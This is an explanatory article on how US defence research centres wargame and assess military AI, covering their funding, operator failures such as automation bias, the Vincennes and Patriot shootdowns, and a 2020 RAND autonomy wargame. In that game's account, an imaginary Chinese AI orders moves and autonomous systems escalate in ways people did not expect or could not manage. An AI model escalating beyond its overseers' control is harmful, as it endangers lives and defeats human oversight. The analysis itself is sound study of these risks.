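# Wargames and risk assessments of near-term military AI by defence departments and their research centres

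## What the research centres do and what a wargame can show

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences of one another's choices. Armed forces have long used wargames to try out plans and train officers. Defence departments now also use them, along with discussion exercises and written risk assessments, to study artificial intelligence. The systems they study include uncrewed vehicles that steer and sometimes fire on their own, software that picks targets out of images or ranks plans for a commander, and language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions, give advice or play a role in a game. Much of the concern is about the people who use these systems. A tool that performs well in a laboratory can still fail when a tired officer relies on it in a crisis, or when an adversary misreads what it does.

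In the United States, the Department of Defense (which also uses the title Department of War under Executive Order 14347) gives much of this work to research centres outside government that depend mainly on government funding.

### Why the Pentagon uses outside centres

The US Department of Defense relies on research centres partly because it lacks the capacity to run all the wargames it needs. Naval War College officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they could meet about 40% of the demand for their games (*Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD’s Wargaming Efforts*, 2023). In the same report, eight of the eleven combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as space, said they lacked the resources for the games they needed, and Indo-Pacific Command relied almost entirely on outsiders.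 Centres can also recruit scientists and engineers more easily because many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors, as the congressional analyst Gallo (2026) explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*.

The federally funded research and development centre, or FFRDC, has the closest tie to its sponsor. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, reserves the label for a body that meets a long-term research need better than an agency's own staff or ordinary contractors could. The centre must act in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and the government does not intend it to use its privileges to compete with private firms. In exchange, it gets access to government and company data, some of it sensitive or proprietary,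 that an ordinary contractor would not see. For example, a study of how a drone's software handles unexpected situations may need the manufacturer's own test results, which the manufacturer would not willingly give to a rival.

Defence officials told GAO that some outside providers could not get highly classified intelligence data, and that one FFRDC knew too little about certain underwater capabilities to judge the players' moves.

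An FFRDC contract runs for up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it after a review. The Pentagon has usually renewed these contracts without competition; RAND has run the Air Force's studies centre since 1946. The Pentagon then funds work through task orders. In mid-2026 one of its contracting offices awarded RAND's National Defense Research Institute a task order worth $452.5 million for research, simulations and wargames, according to the notice in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. Congress limits the total by capping the staff time that the Pentagon may buy from its ten centres. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* page gives the ceiling as 6,053 staff-years, of which 1,148 go to centres for studies and analysis.

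The Pentagon sponsors 15 university affiliated research centres (UARCs), which work under a similar arrangement within universities. Under the criteria in the department's *Engagement Guide* (2013), a UARC receives on average more than $6 million a year in contracts awarded without competition, and in return maintains specified skills that the department considers essential. It also has a teaching mission and more freedom than an FFRDC to bid for other research contracts.

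These are the centres that matter most for the study of military AI and its operators:

| Centre | Type and main sponsor | Work |
|---|---|---|
| RAND: Project AIR FORCE, Arroyo Center, National Defense Research Institute | FFRDCs for the Air Force, the Army and the Office of the Secretary | Strategy, risk assessment, force design, wargames |
| Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) | FFRDC, Navy | Studies and wargames on naval operations |
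| Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) | FFRDC, Office of the Secretary | Analysis of weapons programmes and their tests |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | FFRDC, Pentagon research office | Prototypes of sensors and other new technology |
| MITRE's National Security Engineering Center | FFRDC, Pentagon research office | Engineering of large systems with many parts |
| Software Engineering Institute, Carnegie Mellon | FFRDC, Pentagon research office | Software and AI engineering |
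| Sandia National Laboratories | FFRDC, Department of Energy | Nuclear weapons engineering and security research |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | UARC, Navy | Engineering of weapons and sensors, analysis, wargames |

Most of these bodies are non-profit, but the regulation also lets an industrial firm run an FFRDC, and a limited liability company runs Sandia. The studies centres are small compared with the laboratories. According to Gallo's figures, the Pentagon's five studies centres together spent about $492 million of federal research money in fiscal 2024, while Lincoln Laboratory alone spent $1.36 billion.

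### The sponsor's money

A centre's sponsor approves its work, pays for it and decides whether to renew the contract, so there is reason to doubt how freely the centre can criticise the sponsor's weapons. A designer can easily bias a wargame by writing in an unrealistic assumption or a scenario with only one plausible ending, and both officials and wargame providers acknowledged to GAO that games are open to this. *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), from the think tank CNAS, is more critical, arguing that many games produce reports that rest on bad data and reflect institutional and personal bias.

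RAND says in *How We're Funded* that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias whoever pays for it. A better defence is that the alternatives have conflicts of interest of their own. One combatant command told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that it wondered whether an aerospace contractor had used a game it ran to promote systems it also sold. Staff who game their own commander's plan have reason to avoid an embarrassing result. A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) sells no weapons, and it can refuse to run a game if the sponsor compromises the centre's objectivity. In 2019 GAO found that all five of the Pentagon's studies centres had conflict-of-interest policies in line with the rules.

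That deals with commercial interest but does much less about dependence on a sponsor. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the civilian staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office from 118 to 30 and ended its contractor support. CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* that IDA lost every task it had from that office, and that its president told employees the institute could not sustain its staffing. Hegseth's stated reason was that much of the office's work was redundant, not an unwelcome finding by IDA. Even so, the managers of any centre will have noticed how fast a sponsor can withdraw.

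### How people and machines fail together

A human-machine team consists of people and an AI or autonomous system that share a task. *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (Atlantic Council, 2023) lists four elements of such a team: the human, the machine, the interaction between them, and the interface, which is the displays and controls the human uses to work with the machine. The machine can be software with no physical form, such as a decision-support system that sorts information or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person.

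In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) imagines a navy enforcing a blockade with uncrewed weapons set to attack any foreign craft that comes within a certain distance. Suppose the weapons are armed boats, and an officer ashore supervises them using a screen that labels each approaching vessel as military or civilian.

An officer may accept a wrong label from AI software without checking it, an error known as automation bias. The same bias occurs in wargaming itself. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) points out that players will debate a human umpire's ruling on whether a carrier survived a missile salvo, but often accept the same ruling from a computer model without question. Under-trust is the opposite error, as when an officer dismisses a correct warning after several false alarms. Training that makes operators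 more suspicious of the software may reduce automation bias but increase under-trust. Analysts therefore learn little from how often people overrule the software in an exercise unless they also know when it was right.

Some failures, such as loss of situational awareness and mode confusion, have little to do with trust. An officer who has let the software sort the traffic for six hours may lose track of which ships are where, and then have no mental picture of the sea to fall back on if the screen freezes. Mode confusion is a mistake about the machine's settings, as when an officer believes the boats will request permission before they fire, but a colleague on the previous watch has switched them to fire on their own.

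### Three kinds of escalation

Any of these errors could stay a local mishap or widen a conflict. Sacks distinguishes two ways a conflict can grow without anyone wanting it to.

Accidental escalation begins with an event that nobody intended. For example, one of the boats sinks a trawler because of a faulty sensor, and the navy of the trawler's country shoots back. Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act that one side did not expect the other to see as escalatory. The blockading navy might switch its boats to autonomous fire and announce this only to keep ships away, but the adversary takes the announcement as preparation for an attack and strikes first. Deliberate escalation occurs when a government knowingly raises the level of violence, for instance by ordering the boats to sink a warship so that the convoy behind it will turn back.

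Automation bias can lead an officer to order an attack on a ferry because the screen labels it a warship. Mistaken engagements like this count as accidental even though the officer fired on purpose, because nobody wanted to attack a ferry. An analyst could not classify them from the moves alone, so a useful game also needs a record of what the players believed and why they acted.

### What each kind of study can establish

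In a risk assessment, analysts go through the system on paper, without players. They list the ways the boats or their supervisor might fail, estimate how likely and how harmful each failure would be, and propose safeguards. This can reveal a hazard in the design and help a department decide what to test first. However, the probabilities are often expert guesses, and the method does not show how a commander would behave under pressure.

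In a tabletop exercise, officers talk through a scenario with a facilitator. They might discuss, for example, who should call whom after a boat has sunk a ferry. The Pentagon tends to treat this as a type of wargame and uses it to find gaps in what its forces can do. It works well for this purpose, and an hour's discussion may be enough to discover that no one in the room has clear authority to recall the boats. But participants only describe what they would do, and there is no opponent to exploit a bad decision.

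A wargame adds an opponent. Compton and colleagues, of the Naval War College's War Gaming Department, describe the usual sequence. The Blue team develops courses of action (alternative military plans), chooses among them and writes orders, and the opposing Red team does the same. Umpires then decide what the two sets of orders lead to (adjudication), using the best available data, their professional judgement and sometimes dice. The players see the outcome and move again.

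Most such games are exploratory, as was RAND's early crisis game with autonomous forces. A group plays through a problem once or a few times to see what comes up. This can show that a chain of events is possible and reveal the reasoning that leads people along it. Admiral Chester Nimitz said after the Second World War that officers had played out the war with Japan beforehand in the Naval War College's game rooms so often, and in so many ways, that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. The games had widened the range of events those officers could imagine, but had not forecast the war. Defence officials stressed to GAO that wargames do not predict the future and that no single game should justify a major decision. Participants may also draw quite different lessons from the same game, as the wargame designer Becca Wasser observed in Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking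 Wargames, Report Finds*.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) strictly defines an analytic wargame as an experiment. The designers state a hypothesis, hold everything constant except what they want to test, and play many times. For the blockade, half the teams would get the labelling software and half would not, and all would have the same map, orders and intelligence. If the two groups' behaviour differed by more than chance would produce, that would be evidence that the software caused the difference. GAO uses "analytic" more loosely, for any game meant to produce insight rather than to teach, so a game called "analytic" in a report's title may not be a controlled experiment. League and Dawson complain that most of the self-described analytic games they have reviewed lack adequate controls or a proper measure of statistical significance. They also warn that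 games push players towards action in a way that real crises do not.

For many questions, Compton and colleagues would be right to object that seeking quantitative rigour in a wargame misunderstands the method, whose value lies in the players' arguments. But the claim that AI advice makes commanders more likely to escalate is about rates and causes, so a discussion among one group of players cannot support it, however rich.

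### How many games it takes

Suppose that a centre plays the same nuclear crisis three times, with new players each time, and nobody uses a nuclear weapon. Let p be the true rate of nuclear use, meaning the share of games that would include it if the centre could go on playing for ever. One game stays non-nuclear with probability 1 − p. If the games are independent, all three do so with probability (1 − p)^3. A common convention is to reject any value of p that would have made the observed result less than 5% likely. The limit lies where

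(1 − p)^3 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

Three games without nuclear use are therefore compatible with any true rate of nuclear use from zero to about 63%. They can exclude only rates above that, and the calculation gives no reason to think 63% is likely.

Running more games reduces the uncertainty slowly. Ten games in a row without nuclear use lower the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability to 26%, and it takes 59 to bring the limit below 5%. Comparisons require even more games. If an AI adviser doubled the rate of nuclear use from 10% to 20%, a centre would need roughly 200 games with the adviser and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The Pentagon's Wargaming Incentive Fund has mostly made awards of $200,000 to $500,000 from a budget of $10 million a year. If each award paid for a single game, 400 games would use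 up at least eight years of that budget.

Adding players to a wargame does not provide more runs from which to estimate how often an outcome occurs. The Navy logistics game that GAO observed in May 2022 had more than 200 participants, but it was still one run. Shorter games with smaller teams cost less to repeat. So do games with language models as players, because a computer can run the same crisis hundreds of times. However, the resulting rate describes how that model plays that scenario, and whether it is much of a guide to human commanders is disputed.

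### What stays out of public view

Pentagon wargames are usually classified and held in secure rooms, and many of their reports are classified too. Records are poor even inside the department. The Joint Staff keeps a repository of games at the Secret level, but most sponsors don't have to contribute to it. Several service wargaming officials told GAO they did not know it existed, and others believed it was no longer maintained. Some results were never recorded. Labels are also inconsistent. Military Times' *The Pentagon’s research infrastructure is ‘deteriorating,’ study finds* (2026) reports that a Pentagon study of its own laboratories and research centres found that the same technical field might appear as "Human-Machine Teaming", "Autonomy and Teaming" or "AI Agent Development", depending on who reported it.

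In 2022 the Marine Corps told its Warfighting Laboratory to put unclassified summaries of its main force-design games online. But the games the public can read about are probably not representative. Universities and think tanks publish far more readily than military staffs, and games that use a missile's true range or a real war plan are seldom published. Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, told GAO that it runs nearly all its games with its own people, so published games on AI and nuclear decisions are likely to come from groups that are not close to the people who would advise a president.

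## Automated war games and operator accidents before modern AI, 1980–2015

By 1980 the Pentagon was paying researchers to build a war game that could run without players, so that a computer could replay the same war with one assumption changed. The work took place at the RAND Strategy Assessment Center, a programme that the Pentagon's Director of Net Assessment supported. Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, described its purpose as improving strategy analysis by using automated games to examine many scenarios. Later exercises with AI drew on this work and on a series of accidents in which the crews of highly automated weapons shot down the wrong aircraft.

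### Sam and Ivan

In *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (1982), Levin and Builder wanted the reasons for players' decisions to be open to inspection. Someone who orders a strike in a game may be unable to explain it afterwards, but a program's decisions follow from its rules, which another analyst can read, dispute and change before running the game again. Their demonstration took nine months and automated the whole game, from the force calculations to the players' decisions. RAND showed a first version in January 1981. A later RAND note on its successor called that first version primitive.

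In the mature system, a program named Sam made the American decisions and one named Ivan made the Soviet ones. Both followed if–then rules that specialists had written, and neither learned from data. An invented example of such a rule is "if enemy tanks have crossed the Rhine and the allied line will break within two days, request permission to use short-range nuclear weapons."

In outline, each turn began with the model of the national leadership selecting a broad course, such as holding at the present level or escalating, based on the state of the war. An "analytic war plan", which a RAND note describes as a rule-based logic structure, turned that course into military orders. Combat models then calculated losses and movements, and the new situation went back to Sam and Ivan. Both Sam and Ivan had more than one version, so an analyst could test a strategy against different kinds of Soviet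 leadership. People could also play any of the roles, although Bennett and Davis (1984), in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, reported that learning to use humans and machines together in a game was very challenging.

The system did not stay as open as Levin and Builder had hoped. Andrew Keith's 2025 thesis, summarised in Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline*, found that the rules became too opaque for government users and military staff to interpret or control, and that these users gave up the programs as practical decision-making tools. Each rule may have been readable on its own, but to explain a particular escalation, a staff officer would have had to trace how a great many rules combined.

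### Nuclear use with people and with programs

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, a study of language models as players, write that early US military efforts to replace human players with computer models led to more "rational" play but also more nuclear use. Their source, Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), does not show this. Emery compares two RAND games from the 1950s, both with human players, a quarter of a century before Sam and Ivan.

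RAND's mathematicians built the first game hoping to test Cold War strategies with it. The players jointly ran nineteen countries with simple economies. They traded, formed alliances and fought under fixed rules, on boards that everyone could see. A table set the damage from a hydrogen bomb attack. Under one set of conditions, the target lost half its capital and 30% of its population. In one round, the American and Soviet players opened by bombing each other, and a third player, a fictional Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two years of game time and ended in atomic war.

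RAND's social scientists thought this design ridiculous and made their own, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists played governments and submitted written moves to referees, who decided how much to tell the other teams. A "Committee on Nature" added famines, deaths of important people and other events outside any government's control. In the last round, thirteen people, including three senior diplomats, spent nearly all their time on the game for a month. Andrew Marshall, who helped write the rules, later directed the Pentagon office that supported the automated games.

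Players did not use nuclear weapons in any of the four rounds. W. P. Davison of RAND recalled that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

Emery argues that realism caused the difference by engaging the players' emotions and, through them, their moral judgement. The archival evidence for the difference in outcomes is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Emery grants that nobody can be certain why the mathematicians' players bombed so freely, and that they may have been pushing the boundaries of an unrealistic game. The social scientists' rules also favoured restraint. The Soviet and European teams had to act as they thought their real governments would, and referees could reject moves they found infeasible. There were also only four rounds. Even if the rounds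 were independent, they could not exclude a true rate as high as 53%, and several people took part in both the first and the last.

A larger set of games comes from MIT, which adopted the social scientists' format. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined 26 of them, played between 1958 and 1972, and found nuclear use in two. Emery takes this as support for his theory. But Pauly found that players held back mainly because of deterrence, practicality and reputation, and seldom made ethical arguments. Emery replies that the strategic jargon of the time shut out moral argument, so players made moral choices without saying so. That is possible but hard to test, because the theory would then fit the games whether or not players talked about morality.

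Neither the RAND games of the 1950s nor the MIT games measure what happens when a program replaces a person. Olaf Helmer, one of the mathematicians, described his human player as "something like an analogue computer", but the player was still a person, so Emery's evidence suggests at most that abstract rules and tidy casualty tables make it easier for people to use nuclear weapons. A RAND report on modelling national decisions describes scenarios with Sam and Ivan that end in general nuclear war and others that stop short of it. The outcome of a run depended on thresholds that the programmers had written, so a count of nuclear uses would mostly reflect those thresholds.

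Both 1950s games left out accidental nuclear launches. The best evidence of how crews misread automated systems comes from real operations with conventional weapons.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) reports that the ship pursued the gunboats in Iranian territorial waters, although its crew said in radio warnings that it was in international waters.

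The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. Its crew had reason to expect an air attack. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airfield, Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an assault over the 4 July weekend.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes and testimony diverge within three minutes of the flight's take-off.

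| Local time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | The identification supervisor sees a military code and reports a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | The ship tells its headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
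| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, then 14; 11,230 feet, then 12,000 | The tactical information coordinator starts to report a descent |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch | Two missiles leave the ship; the first hits at 13,500 feet |

The F-14 report came from a distance setting that had to be adjusted by hand. Ships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query, which the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Any aircraft may answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent a Mode III code throughout. The identification supervisor was using a separate unit that accepted replies only from a chosen distance, which did not change as the aircraft he had selected on his screen moved. He left it set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The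 unit received a Mode II code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the airfield, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

The tactical information coordinator, whose job included informing the officers about air contacts, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. He still became convinced that it was an F-14. When it was about 15 miles away, he began calling out a falling altitude, although his own console would have shown it rising. The large screens that the captain watched could not show altitude in real time. The captain's main air-defence adviser had the figure on a small display directly in front of him but passed on the coordinator's report without checking. The adviser testified that the data meant nothing to him because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable.

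Two Navy medical officers advised Fogarty that the coordinator might unconsciously have distorted what he saw to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that the coordinator may have confused distance with altitude, or called out shrinking distances that others took for altitudes. Several men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one man's figure to a reading 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the wreckage fell.

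Track numbers on the displays could also mislead operators. The ship first reported the airliner to other vessels as track 4474. The number then changed to 4131, and by 10:22 the old number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. One operator called up 4474 for five seconds. Fogarty found that 4131 had never referred to two aircraft at once and ruled out that kind of mix-up, but anyone who entered the earlier number from memory would have read another aircraft's speed and height.

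When Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, he had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds and had spent most of that time directing the gun battle. A shell had jammed in one gun, the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment were falling off the consoles. The first report of a descent reached him only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. He also knew that the aircraft had not answered repeated warnings. Its pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

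About 18 miles away, the frigate Sides was tracking the same aircraft. Its crew read a civilian code and saw the aircraft climbing, and two of them identified it as a regular passenger flight. The captain judged it no threat, though his decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He recommended no punishment and held that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle. His superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal, and censured the adviser for passing it on. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could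 still have attacked. On Crowe's recommendation, the defence secretary withdrew the censure.

The military was judging its own conduct, and Iran supplied neither the flight recorder nor the wreckage. The tapes still contradicted the Pentagon's first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The plane was in fact slower, climbing and inside the corridor. The tapes did not show what Rogers and his adviser had looked at, because investigators could not extract a record of the actions at their consoles.

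No error in the radar or the main computer contributed to the shooting. Operators got the aircraft's identity and altitude wrong, and the interface made both mistakes easy to make and hard to notice. Fogarty asked the Navy to find a way to make the query unit follow the selected aircraft, and to consider showing altitude on the large screens. Crowe wanted more "human engineering" of the displays so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest.

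### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile-defence system. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, its radar detects and identifies targets and a computer manages the launches, though the crew can override it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against radar-homing missiles. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

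The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, examined all three. William Delaney of MIT Lincoln Laboratory co-chaired its task force, and Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses briefed it at three meetings. The full report is classified. According to the public summary, the Patriot system itself had misclassified one of the aircraft it shot down as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

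The identification equipment that should have exposed the mistake also performed very badly. Training exercises had revealed this weakness before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve and money to fix it. The crews could not easily ask anyone else either, because the data links between Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and radar aircraft were so poor. A battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak connection to its own battalion.

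The public summary gives no decision times. *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, a post on the commentator's blog flyingpenguin and so a much weaker source, says the battery that hit the Tornado had about sixty seconds to decide. It also says the aircraft's identification equipment had lost power without the crew knowing.

Patriot's designers built it for heavy missile attacks, in which a slow crew would lose the battery. The board found that its operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. In Iraq, however, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, which was about one per 20,000 sorties but 18% of its eleven engagements. A crew that followed the software every time and stopped every missile could still kill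 friendly pilots, because with so many aircraft flying, even a low rate of misclassification could cause some to be shot down.

The operators' share of the blame is harder to determine. They let the engagements go ahead, but in many cases the board found too little data to establish the exact causes. It judged that the displays, software and operating philosophy were poorly suited to the conditions, and recommended changes that would give operators more oversight and control.

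### How far over-trust explains the accidents

According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, Major General Michael Vane, then chief of the Army's air defence artillery, worried about a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation" among Patriot crews, and in 2004 the Army Research Laboratory began a review at his request. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses Patriot and Aegis as a case study and attributes automation bias to Army and Navy policies and procedures. That explanation fits the Defense Science Board's finding better than individual carelessness does, because the Patriot operators were doing what the Army had trained them to do.

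Over-trust can explain an accident only if the machine was wrong and the crew had some reason to doubt it. The Patriot crews accepted the software's wrong classifications, but their identification equipment was unreliable and their links to other radars were poor, so a more sceptical crew would often have had nothing to check the screen against. Holding fire on suspicion alone might have saved the two aircraft, but it would also have risked letting through some of the nine real missiles.

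Aegis, the main system on the Vincennes, was right. The identification supervisor relied too readily on one reading from a badly set unit, a small case of over-trust in a machine. After that, the crew trusted one another more than the computer. Training them to be more suspicious of Aegis could have made things worse. Trusting it more might not have saved the airliner either, because Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. Crowe thought that without the F-14 label the crew would still have treated the contact as "unidentified assumed hostile".

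*Machine Failing* (2024) traces both cases to how the military buys and develops software, without denying that people made mistakes. The official findings support this well. Fogarty noted that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for use in the open ocean, but the Vincennes was using them a few minutes' flight from an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. Patriot's automatic protocol was likewise suited to a massed missile attack, which never came. Design does not explain everything, though, because the crew of the Sides identified the aircraft correctly in the same crowded strait.

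The Army psychologist John Hawley, who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, emphasized training. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), quoted by Breaking Defense, he warned that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If he is right, the extra operator control that the Defense Science Board wanted would do little good until the Army also taught its crews when the software was likely to be wrong.

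## RAND's first wargames with autonomous forces, 2018–2020

In 2020 RAND published reports on two wargames in which some weapons could fire without human permission, whereas a person could still have held fire on the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries. One game simulated a crisis between China and the United States and its allies, and the other a battle between US and Russian armoured vehicles. The autonomous weapons in both were imaginary, so the scenario and rules determined their abilities. RAND's public summaries of the reports name no sponsor for either game.

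### A crisis in East Asia

The larger game appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by RAND's Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues. Wong said in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that the team wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if both sides made decisions at machine speed. They set the game in a future where China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every country had AI and autonomous systems. The designers had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring.

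The report classifies autonomous systems by form and speed. Systems "at rest" exist only as software, while systems "in motion" are vehicles or weapons. Either kind may make decisions too fast for a person to take part, or slowly enough for people to work with it. Software that defends against a cyberattack is at rest and fast, while software that assembles a picture of the battlefield for a commander is at rest and slow. A warship's missile defence is in motion and fast. A drone that circles an area looking for a target is in motion but usually leaves time for a person to intervene.

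The two sides combined people and machines in opposite ways, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank. China left many battlefield decisions to AI, but its forces had modernised slowly and still had crews. The United States and Japan mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent uncrewed machines into the field.

China opened the game by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. This made little difference because the carrier was so old-fashioned. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous, and China watched without taking further action.

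China next tried to blockade Japan, and its AI sent one destroyer to one port. The US players were bewildered and saw no point in the move. When the blockade failed, China escalated to unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-launched drones to stop Japanese civilian vessels from leaving port. The campaign sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies then decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. Wong told RAND's interviewer that it was a different game after that.

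China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the US and Japanese fleets around the Senkakus. Despite their defences, the ships suffered some damage and casualties. Both fleets withdrew beyond the range of China's missiles, and China declared victory. The game ended there, although the US players said they would next have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

### Whether speed caused the escalation

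One of RAND's findings from the game was that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The moves in the game are good evidence that the escalation was inadvertent, but much weaker evidence that speed caused it.

China's attacks on the cargo ship and the aircraft fit the definition well. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation points out that these may have looked like low-risk targets because nobody was aboard. The United States and Japan saw a series of attacks that they had to stop, and they did so by sinking a Chinese submarine. China had then lost a crew without having killed anyone, and each side could believe that the other had escalated first.

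The Sasakawa account does not describe any step where machine speed mattered, as it would have if China's drones had attacked the cargo ship before an officer could call them off. The US and Japanese players, who had kept people in charge, sank the submarine after several provocations and had time to think about it. The sinking brought deaths into what had been a contest between machines.

In the RAND interview, Wong said the machines escalated in ways that humans did not expect and could not manage. This description fits the blockade better than the sinking of the submarine. A lone destroyer outside one port might have been a cautious first step, a warning or a blunder. The US players could not tell which, because they did not know the AI's objective. They would have had the same problem even if the AI had taken a week to choose the destroyer.

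Laoshi was also imaginary, so its decisions must have come from people at the exercise or from rules people had written for it. The game could therefore show how experienced players react to a baffling order from a machine, but not whether a real military AI would give one.

RAND called the report exploratory and recommended playing more scenarios. That caution is right, since a single game that escalates can rule out only true escalation rates below about 5%. Wong valued games for a different reason. She quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who had also designed games at RAND, as saying that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. Her team had imagined robots fighting a war that nobody noticed, and the game gave them a plausible series of steps by which such a war could start killing people.

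### Who decides and who is in the field

RAND's researchers concluded from the game that escalation is less likely, and a miscalculation does less harm, when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. People can stop to reconsider, and the loss of a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. The researchers considered the reverse most dangerous, with machines making the decisions and people in the line of fire. An unexpected order may then go out before anyone can stop it, and the response may kill a crew.

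The Sasakawa Peace Foundation also concludes that the more cautious mix left the United States and Japan reacting to China, which chose when to escalate. If this is a general pattern, commanders who keep people in charge will come under pressure to hand more decisions to machines whenever they seem to be losing the initiative.

The game cannot establish that pattern, because the two sides differed in their aims as well as their equipment. China set out to change the region and the allies set out to stop it, so China would probably have moved first with any mix of forces. To separate the effects of aims and equipment, the designers would have had to replay the crisis with the mixes exchanged, so that a machine-led United States force faced a Chinese force in which officers made the decisions. China's apparent victory is also doubtful, because it was partly a result of the game stopping before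 the United States could respond to the missile attack.

### Autonomy settings as a signal

RAND also found that players chose different autonomous settings for their systems to signal resolve and commitment. The missile defences off the Senkakus are the clearest case in the published moves. An adversary may hope that an officer who must approve each shot will hesitate, and a navy can remove that hope by handing the decision to the machine. The logic is similar to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, so that only the other driver can still swerve.

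Throwing away the steering wheel works in a game of chicken because the other driver can see it happen. China could not see a software setting on a US Navy ship, so it would have to trust the navy's announcement, and the navy could secretly change the setting back a minute later. Players in a wargame may believe such an announcement more readily than a real government would.

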